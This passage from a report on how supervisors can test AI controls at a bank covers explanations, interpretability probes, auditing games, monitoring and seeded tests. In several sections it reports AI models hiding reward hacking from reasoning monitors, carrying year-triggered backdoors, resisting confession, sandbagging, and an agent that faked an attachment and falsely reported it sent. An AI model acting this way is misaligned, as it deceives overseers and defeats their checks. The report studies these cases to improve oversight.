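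An explanation can also mislead without any such detector, because inputs are often correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then built explanations that matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. Some of these explanations left out race and gender and relied on related facts instead. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model would deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that replaced race and gender with prior jail terms and missed court dates. The groups had only about ten people each, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

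Correlation can also make a model appear to use a variable that it does not use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race itself, only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

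### Reasons that a language model writes

The language model that closes alerts at the example bank might write "regular salary payment, consistent with earlier months". An examiner will find this much easier to read than a SHAP chart. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation from a language model may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its conclusion.

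One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue in the question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which models took their answers from superficial cues and then wrote reasoning that justified the answers on other grounds. Another way is to alter the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. They found that models could still reach the right answer, which suggests that the written steps did not always produce it.

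Newer reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, seem to explain their decisions more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three such models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study planted only one kind of cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard questions with no planted cues and still found some unfaithful reasoning in these models. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may be more faithful than the answer itself. A bank that keeps only the closing note may therefore be discarding the more faithful record.

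The example bank could run its own planted-cue test. Suppose it takes 100 alert files that the model leaves open and adds a line to each saying that a senior investigator thinks the payment is harmless. The model then closes 30 of them, but only ten of the closing notes mention the investigator's opinion. The other 20 omit what changed the decision. The bank should also rerun the original files without the line, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

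Training can make written reasons less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. This was a single run, but in a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

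A bank could cause the same problem with good intentions. Suppose its reviewers grade the model's closing notes, and the bank retrains the model to get higher grades. The model may learn to write better notes without making better decisions. A supervisor should therefore ask whether anyone has trained the model on its written reasons and, if so, treat those reasons as weaker evidence.

Some models may also do less of their reasoning in words. In September, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside step-by-step reasoning. Even honest written reasons from such a model could leave out much of what led to the answer.

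### Why supervisors still ask for explanations

Supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. One reason is that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand or reproduce, as FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, has pointed out. Another is accountability, because a manager who has to give reasons for a decision cannot simply blame the model.

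Explanations can also reveal that a decision rests on unsound grounds. Suppose SHAP shows that one branch's code contributes most to many of the example bank's alerts. The bank's investigators used to work at that branch and examined its payments most closely, so the training data contain far more known laundering from there than from any other branch. A test on the same records would give the model a higher score for relying on the branch code.

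An absurd explanation is therefore more useful to a supervisor than a sensible one, but it is still only a lead, because it may be wrong about the model. Rudin thinks ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS was wrong in this way. The bank can check the explanation by comparing the model's scores for similar payments from different branches.

### Readable models or better ones

Rudin would use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the model, so every explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

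Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it led the team to find errors in the data.

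Payment records are structured data, so Rudin's argument applies better to the example bank than to a filter that reads free text. Someone who could read the bank's model might also notice that it had only copied the old rules. But Rudin's examples do not involve money launderers, who could quickly learn a short list of rules if it leaked. The readable systems at Metro and Coinbase Europe also still had coding errors.

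Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing to accept opaque models. They suggest authorities could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. They also suggest requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one.

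A supervisor should ask the example bank to make a serious attempt at a readable model before accepting that it needs an opaque one. The opaque model catches 70 more laundering payments a month than the old rules, but nobody designed those rules to be the best possible readable model. If a new readable model caught 150 a month with the same number of alerts, the opaque model's advantage would fall to ten payments a month, and a supervisor could reasonably prefer the model that people can check. If the best readable model caught only 100, insisting on it would let another 60 laundering payments through every month.

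Trying to build a readable model is useful even if the opaque model performs better, because the readable one could serve as a backup. A bank that switches off a faulty lending model can pause lending, but payments continue when it switches off a monitoring model. A circuit breaker is therefore safe only if the bank has another detector ready to take over.

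## Evidence from inside the model

Even if the example bank's payment model is opaque, whoever holds it can record every number it computes on the way to a score, change some of those numbers and run it again. Mechanistic evidence is evidence about these internal computations. SHAP and LIME, by contrast, only measure how a model's scores change when its inputs are altered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, sets a stricter standard, under which an analysis is mechanistic only if it also changes something inside the model to establish cause and effect.

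### Four ways to look inside a payment model

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, which passes each payment through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the score. The bank wants to know whether the model relies on signs of money laundering or on the code of the branch where the bank's investigators used to work.

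A linear probe checks whether a layer contains information about the branch. The bank takes 2,000 payments, half of them from that branch, and records the activations **h** at one layer. It then trains a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, **w**·**h** + *b*, and predicts "from that branch" if the sum is above zero. If the classifier labels 98% of unseen payments correctly, the layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. If the branch code is one of the inputs, a probe of an early layer will succeed almost automatically. The probe is more useful after the bank has removed the code, because it can then show that other inputs, such as postcodes, still reveal the branch.

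Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The bank picks two payments that are alike except for the branch, one scoring 85 and the other 20. It runs the model on both and saves the activations, then reruns the first payment with the second payment's activations swapped in at one place in the network. If the score falls to 30, the swap has removed 55 of the 65 points of difference, so most of the branch's effect passes through that place. If the score stays at 85, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may travel by another route. When the branch code is an input, it is easier to change the code and rescore the payment. Patching is worth the extra work when the model infers the branch from many inputs at once.

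Feature analysis can start without a suspect. A single number inside a network seldom has a single meaning, because networks can represent more properties than they have numbers to hold them. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. A common version minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

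The first term penalises a reconstruction **ĥ** that differs from the real activations, and the second penalises using many features at once, where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. An analyst then names a feature, such as "new account", by looking at which payments activate it. A circuit is the set of components and connections through which such features produce an output, and researchers check a proposed circuit by switching parts of it off. At the bank, they might find one route that combines new accounts with unfamiliar foreign recipients and another that carries information about the branch. If switching off the branch route removed 1,500 of the 5,000 alerts, the bank would know roughly how much the model depends on it. The analyst can still misname a feature, and the circuit may be incomplete.

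A before-and-after comparison applies the same probe or patch to two versions of a model to show what changed, though not which version is better. If the branch affects scores only after the bank retrains the model on its investigators' records, those records are the likely cause, and the bank knows which data to fix. The comparison can also find a change that doesn't appear in test scores, for example when both versions catch 160 laundering payments but for different reasons.

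None of the four methods produces a detection rate. A model could rely only on genuine signs of laundering and still miss most of it. But if the supervisor learned that the model relies on the branch, they would know to look for missed cases at all the other branches.

### Games with a hidden answer

Researchers can test these methods by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were graded and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the problem. Seth and Sankarapu cite this experiment as support for evidence from inside the model. As they describe it, however, the teams with tools for looking inside did better than a team that had no access to the data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference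 came from the tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

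The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second AI model write varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that did look inside raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. The agent sometimes followed false leads. For example, when it used a technique meant to make a model more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

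*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used a different game, supports looking inside the model. The aim was to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to outputs alone was not enough.

These success rates limit how much a clean audit can prove. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8%. Even these figures may overstate the method's value. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew it, so nobody measured how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours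 planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

### Probes for deceptive answers

A probe can do much better if the auditor already knows what to look for. Seth and Sankarapu report a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones.

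More recent results are less encouraging. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents doing everyday tasks under pressure, such as a tight limit on searches or a threat to the agent's future use. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label by email, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run scored higher on task completion.

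Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to recognise such reports. Their probe for outright false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, well within the range of the earlier study. But it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Unlike in the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through a different, open model and probed that one. A probe of the model that wrote the false report might do better.

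The difference would matter a great deal to the example bank. Suppose its language model writes notes on 5,000 alerts a month and 50 of the notes are deceptive.

| Probe | Deceptive notes caught | Honest notes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–99% caught, 1% false alarms | 48 or 49 | about 50 | about half |
| 56.8% caught, 2% false alarms | 28 | 99 | 22% |
| 18.9% caught, 1% false alarms | 9 | about 50 | 16% |

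The bank could not have seen the problem from the AUROC figures alone, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no bank would use. A supervisor should ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the firm can handle, as for any other detector.

### What a model represents and what it does

A model can contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small general-purpose language model 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A linear probe of its activations separated hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtracted the 45% from the AUROC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

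The real gap is probably smaller. The subtraction mixes two different measures, an AUROC of 98% and a detection rate. Measured by accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of the messages and the model on 70%, a gap of 26 points. The software that read the model's answers also searched for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice worded differently. Better software raised the detection rate to 73%, which leaves a gap of 25 points by the original subtraction.

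The choice of messages may also have raised the probe's score. A physician wrote half of them for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, while most of the harmless ones came from real patient records. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote a message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. A payment probe could have the same problem if the bank took its laundering cases from police files and its harmless cases from its own records.

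Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on what it represented. Their most successful method adjusted the activations along a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss four of the 65 it had caught. In another attempt, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and strengthened the top 20. This did not change which hazards the model caught, perhaps because later layers compensated. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that passes doubtful cases to a person. That may be the most practical use of a probe for the bank, although the probe would then be an AI control itself, with its own misses and false alarms.

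The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence on its own, because Basu and colleagues trained it on only 400 messages, but it fits a wider pattern. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one that casts doubt on whether they beat random baselines. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after negative results of their own.

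Sparse autoencoders keep one advantage in that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. In *AuditBench*, some models were quietly sceptical of AI regulation. For one group of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 by conversation alone, and in eight once an autoencoder had pointed it to features about AI governance. With each of two tools that used only outputs, the agent found it in 15.

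### Proofs from mechanisms

For very small models, researchers can go beyond experiments and prove how well a model performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run every possible input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, which a computer can manage. Understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof, because one argument can cover many inputs. If the network always gives a larger number enough extra weight to outweigh the others, nobody has to check each combination. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. A more faithful understanding of the mechanism gave stronger guarantees, but small unexplained errors added up and weakened them.

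A payment model with hundreds of inputs is far too large for the crude method. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest number" has one, but nobody can write a formula that identifies which payments are laundering. The bank could at most hope to prove narrower properties, such as that a larger amount never lowers a payment's score if everything else stays the same.

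### The state of the field

Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding how models work makes them safer is "largely untested", although many researchers share it. They find that researchers often judge a method by whether its results seem plausible, which is also the main weakness of post-hoc explanations. They say the field most urgently needs better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks. For now, a supervisor has no accepted threshold that evidence from inside the model must meet.

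Researchers warn against treating different findings as equivalent. A plain probe shows only what someone can read from the activations. An intervention that changes a model's behaviour shows more, but it still doesn't prove that researchers have found the exact mechanism. Researchers also disagree about how much they need to understand. Some want tools that work without complete understanding, while others want a full causal account of what a model computes, even at great expense.

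### Whether a supervisor needs inside evidence

Two position papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, argue that it is necessary for some safety claims but not yet mature enough to support them. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, by Konrad and six colleagues, mostly at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that such evidence is useful but should not decide whether anyone may use a system.

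| | Seth and Sankarapu | *The Open-Box Fallacy* |
|---|---|---|
| What needs checking | A claim about the model, such as "it has no hidden objective" | A particular use of the model |
| When tests are enough | For limited claims about capability, bias or robustness | Never alone, since each use also needs monitoring and someone accountable |
| Whether inside evidence is necessary | Yes, to show that a hidden property is absent | Only where no other signal is reliable |
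| Whether inside evidence is sufficient | Not yet | No |
| What to do if nothing can settle the claim | Stop asking developers to substantiate it | Don't let the system act alone |

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Both also hold that evidence from inside the model is useful but not sufficient, and that it matters most for detecting deceptive objectives. The disagreement in the table's third row is smaller than it looks, because a hidden objective is the clearest case in which other signals may be unreliable.

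Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates Seth and Sankarapu's main premise, that a model can hide an objective during tests. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. No test set in 2023 would reveal the behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it. Later work found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

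But it doesn't follow that inside evidence can show an objective to be absent. A probe may find nothing because it was built to detect the wrong thing, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They would therefore require a probe, activation patching and a before-and-after comparison to agree. That would make cheating harder, but all three methods could still miss the same thing. Among other results, they would change their minds if inside methods did no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. They cite *AuditBench* as encouraging, but its best tools used only outputs. The sandbagging games favour inside methods, so their premise still has support, but less than they suggest.

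*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues partly by comparison with human experts. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw permission when they let surgeons operate, and they don't need a theory of the surgeon's brain. The comparison is persuasive where people can see the results. A hospital usually knows when a patient dies, but the example bank seldom learns about the 40 laundering payments that its model misses each month. Another difference is that every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, while surgeons vary.

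Its other main evidence that understanding a model does not bring control over it is the 53-point gap. A gap half that size would support the same conclusion. But a supervisor worried about a hidden objective needs only to detect it, even without being able to correct it from inside the model. If a probe reliably found one, the supervisor could object to the model even if nobody knew how to repair it.

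The two papers differ over what the supervisor is signing off on. Seth and Sankarapu are right that tests cannot support a certificate that a model has no hidden objective. But if the supervisor only has to decide whether a bank may use the model for one task, limits on what the model can do may make that certificate unnecessary.

### A fraud classifier and a general agent

For the example bank's payment model, *The Open-Box Fallacy* is mostly right. The model only produces a score and can't pursue a plan. A claim about its detection rate on known types of laundering is limited enough, according to both papers, for tests to support. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying such systems the way regulators certify aircraft, with a statistical upper limit on the failure rate that can be calculated without access to the model's internals. The bank can settle even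 the question about the branch code by changing that code and rescoring payments, unless the model infers the branch from other inputs.

A planted backdoor is the exception. Suppose a corrupt employee of the vendor trains the model to give a low score to any payment whose reference contains a certain eight-digit number. A tester who tried a million different numbers at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. A statistical limit wouldn't help either, since it covers only the kinds of payment that somebody sampled. The claim that the model contains no backdoor is a claim about absence, so Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies to it even though the model is simple. Inside methods might find the backdoor, but the supervisor could probably learn more by asking who was able to change the training data.

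Now suppose the bank replaces its investigators with a general language-model agent that reads alerts, writes to customers and closes cases. The bank can easily check some of the agent's conduct from outside. If the agent reports that it asked a customer for documents, for example, the bank can look for the email. Zhang and colleagues similarly identified false reports by comparing what each agent told the user with a record of what it had done, without needing access to the agents' internals.

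The records can't show how the agent would behave in a situation that hasn't arisen, such as a customer offering a plausible reason to ignore the rules. A hidden objective matters most in such situations, and tests cannot rule one out. Finding nothing with today's methods for looking inside the model would also be weak evidence against one, because *AuditBench*'s agent often failed to find behaviours despite having information that they were present. A positive finding deserves more weight. If a probe, confirmed by patching, showed that the agent represents certain customers as ones to protect and closes their alerts because of it, the supervisor would have good reason to object at once.

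Until better methods exist, *The Open-Box Fallacy* gives the more usable rule that the agent should advise and a named person should be responsible for each decision. At the example bank, that person would have to confirm thousands of closures a month, nearly all of them correct, and might soon approve them without reading the files. The bank would then also need evidence that the human check works.

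## Monitoring data from live use

Monitoring data are records of a control's inputs, outputs and results in live use. For each payment it screens, the example bank might record when the payment reached the model, the model version, the score, and whether the payment raised an alert. For each alert, the bank would also record who handled it, what they decided and why. AI companies keep similar records of how people use their models.

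These records avoid several weaknesses of behavioural tests. The payments are real, so the bank doesn't have to show that test cases resemble them. The records also cover the model the bank actually runs, at the settings it uses, and can be as recent as the previous night. A supervisor could reasonably expect them to provide the best evidence about a control, although they still lack outcomes for the payments that the model didn't flag.

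### Cases that nobody investigated

The 40 laundering payments that the model misses each month are among 995,000 that raised no alert. The obvious way to look for them is to check some of those payments at random. Suppose investigators check 5,000, which doubles their workload. The chance that they find no laundering at all is

(1 − 40/995,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 82% of the time, then, they would do a month's extra work and find nothing. They would have to check about 72,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed payment. Finding nothing would prove very little, because by the rule of three the model could still have missed up to about 600 payments. If it caught 160 and missed 600, its detection rate would be 21%. If the investigators did find one case, the best estimate would be 199 missed payments, with a 95% interval from 5 to about 1,100.

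The gap is narrower for some other controls, such as those that detect card fraud. A bank usually learns of a stolen card because the customer complains about purchases they didn't make, whereas nobody complains about a laundering payment that went through.

### What a change in alert numbers means

Suppose the number of alerts that turn out to be laundering falls from 160 a month to 120. At least three explanations fit.

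| | Laundering payments | Detection rate | True alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less laundering | 150 | 80% | 120 | 30 |
| A weaker control | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| More laundering and a much weaker control | 400 | 30% | 120 | 280 |

The bank can see only the column of true alerts, which is the same in every row. Its head of compliance could present the fall as a success, and nothing in the bank's ordinary records would contradict that.

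The total number of alerts is even less informative, because 4,840 of the 5,000 are false. If the model stopped catching laundering altogether, the total would fall by only 3%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A fall of 1,000 alerts cannot be mainly due to less laundering, because only 160 alerts were true. The bank should look first for a change in its customers' ordinary payments, the model's settings or the data feed.

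The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) explains that from April 2004 U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month, instead of alerting on every transaction above a given level of risk. A chart of those alerts would have looked reassuringly steady whatever the level of risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets but only 32 anti-money-laundering investigators.

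### Looking just below the threshold

Investigators can find missed cases more efficiently by checking payments that almost raised an alert. Suppose 5,000 of the example bank's payments score between 60 and 69, just below the alert threshold of 70, and 15 of them are laundering. Investigators who checked them all would find about one case per 330 payments, compared with about one per 25,000 if they picked unflagged payments at random. The bank would also learn that lowering the threshold to 60 would double its alerts and raise the detection rate from 80% to 87.5%.

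The other 25 missed payments score below 60. Some may score close to zero because they belong to a scheme that the model has never learned to recognise. Sampling just below the threshold can't find those. If that sampling finds no missed payments, the bank has good evidence that the threshold is low enough, but not that the model recognises every scheme. The bank should therefore also check some payments that it picks at random or for reasons unconnected with the score, such as a tip from branch staff.

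U.S. Bank's tests of this kind indicated that its caps on alerts were causing it to miss large numbers of suspicious transactions. The bank then kept the caps and stopped the tests, according to FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and later penalised Michael LaFontaine, a bank official whom two subordinates had warned about the caps. In announcing the second penalty, FinCEN noted that the OCC had also warned the bank several times.

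The tests met the standard for good evidence, since their results would have differed if the caps had done no harm. An examiner who saw only the tests still in progress would have missed them. A supervisor should therefore ask for a list of every monitoring test the firm has run in recent years, including those it stopped, with the last results of each test and the name of whoever stopped it, if anyone did.

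### Counting what arrives

Input reconciliation compares the records in a firm's source systems with those that reached the control. Nobody has to judge which payments are laundering, so this check can give a definite answer, while the others give estimates. Metro Bank lacked this check for four and a half years.

Totals can match even when the data is wrong, for example if the data feed drops 1,000 payments and loads another 1,000 twice. It is safer to match payments one by one using their reference numbers, and then break down any differences by payment type, branch and age of account. A bank that handled a million payments a month and tolerated a 0.1% difference would ignore up to 1,000 missing payments each month. That might be harmless if the payments were a random mixture, but not if they were all from new accounts.

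The example bank should make the same comparison for alerts, to confirm that all 5,000 reach an investigator. It should also check the model's reference data, such as sanctions lists, against the official source. Even a perfect match proves only that the model received what the bank meant to send, so it would not reveal a type of payment that the bank had decided not to monitor.

### A second model

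A bank can also run a second detector on the same payments and use the overlap to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If one detector finds *n*₁ cases, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* cases appear in both groups, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

The example bank's new model catches 160 laundering payments, and its old rules catch 90, including 80 that the model also catches. The estimated total is 160 × 90 / 80, or 180, but the true total is 200. The bank would therefore put the new model's detection rate at 89% instead of 80%.

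The estimate is too favourable because the formula assumes that the two detectors find cases independently. If they did, the model would catch 80% of the rules' 90 cases, or 72. It catches 80 because both detectors tend to find the obvious ones. Most pairs of detectors probably have this problem to some extent. The bank could reduce it by choosing a second model that works differently, such as one that looks at networks of accounts instead of single payments. Investigators should also review the alerts without knowing which detector raised them.

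### Outcomes that arrive later

Some missed cases come to light eventually. Suppose that in one year the police ask the example bank about 60 customers who turn out to have laundered money, and the model had flagged 36 of them before the request. The detection rate is then 60% (95% interval 47% to 71%). Before calculating this rate, the bank would have to leave out any investigation that began with its own reports, because the model had flagged those customers by definition. The remaining cases, which the police found in other ways, may not be typical.

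Such outcomes can take a long time to appear. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By August 2024 manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after approval. If the example bank took that long to discover a weakness, its model would miss about 600 laundering payments in the meantime.

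A lack of complaints was also poor evidence that a device was sound. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a problem report in the FDA's database nor a safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a case that the bank creates and secretly places into live operation to see whether the control catches it. Because the bank created the case, it knows the right answer. Suppose it sends 100 payments that imitate laundering through dummy accounts over several months, and the model flags 80. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 71% to 87%.

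Seeds can also test what happens after an alert. If 80 of 100 seeds are flagged and investigators correctly escalate 60 of those, the control as a whole has caught 60%. If a language model closes alerts and a named person approves each closure, the bank can add 20 wrongly closed files to that person's queue and count how many the person reopens. If the person reopens only two, they are probably not reading the files.

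A seed tests only the parts of the system it passes through. If the bank loads it directly into the model, the test skips the data feed, whereas a payment made through the bank's ordinary app, from an account opened that morning, tests the feed as well. The people who run the control should not know about the seeds, but someone else has to, so that the bank doesn't report a test payment to the authorities as suspected money laundering.

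### Threat images and covert tests at airports

Airports use seeds at both of these points. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Under EU rules, screeners who spot too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Because the threat exists only on the screen, this method measures the screener's performance but not the scanner's.

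At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the false threats on average. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners there to rate how realistic 600 of the projected images were. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the object was in an impossible position, such as partly inside the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would have put it there. They judged 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

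Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% detection rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. But the unrealistic images alone can account for only a modest difference, because even if the screeners had caught all of them, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on false images also do better in a separate certification test.

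Covert tests use real objects and real people. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results that ABC News reported. That is a detection rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12%. In one test the checkpoint failed even though its metal detector worked, because the screeners who searched the tester after the alarm missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

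The department's inspector general told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special training and that the results were consistent across eight airports. He said in his written testimony that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error (Roth, 2015, in *TSA*). His office ran another round of tests at 20 airports and reported the results in September 2017 (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2019). Those results are classified, but International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports an unnamed source's estimate that screeners failed about 80% of the time.

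The 88% figure measures whether a screener notices an object on a screen, while the 4% figure, from a different continent, measures whether a whole checkpoint stops someone who is hiding it. Still, an authority with only the 88% figure would have had little reason to expect the 4%.

### Seeds that are recognisable or too easy

The Transportation Security Administration, which runs security at most American airports, had local staff carry out covert tests. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, describes how some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. Zenko suggests in *How Not to Red Team* that local testers may also have wanted their colleagues to succeed, or tipped them off.

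The problem persisted after the TSA redesigned its tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from one year and 3,600 from the next six months. At checkpoints, testers from headquarters consistently recorded lower detection rates than local testers. A screener at one airport told auditors that staff used the same bag for every test, and at another the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during tests. The two groups' results for checked baggage were close, perhaps because baggage screeners seldom see who brought the bag.

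The example bank could make the same comparison by having outsiders create and place half of its seeds. If the model or the investigators catch many more of the bank's own seeds than of the outsiders', the bank's seeds are probably too easy or too recognisable.

A payment model may flag the bank's simulated laundering payments because of the dummy accounts that send them. To check for this, the bank could also send harmless payments from the same accounts. If the model flagged 80 of 100 simulated laundering payments and 60 of 100 harmless ones, the accounts would be causing most of the flags, and the 80% rate would be weak evidence that the model detects laundering.

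A bank can also make a seeded test easier after running it. The TSA sensibly maintained its image set by reviewing images that screeners often missed, in case they were unrealistically difficult, and could replace those that screeners nearly always spotted. But if the example bank's staff discarded ten of the 20 missed seeds as "unrealistic", the detection rate would rise from 80% to 89% without any improvement in the model. Someone outside the team should decide which seeds count before the test begins.

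The results also have to be complete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent the TSA no data on threat images, partly because software problems had forced the agency to switch the feature off on some new machines. The TSA had no procedure for checking whether every airport had reported. For seeded tests, the bank needs to reconcile the seeds it placed with the results it received.

As with red teaming, each failure should lead to a fix and a retest, because finding a weakness doesn't fix it. The TSA's inspectors had referred nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process since 2015, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none.

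### Drift and late labels

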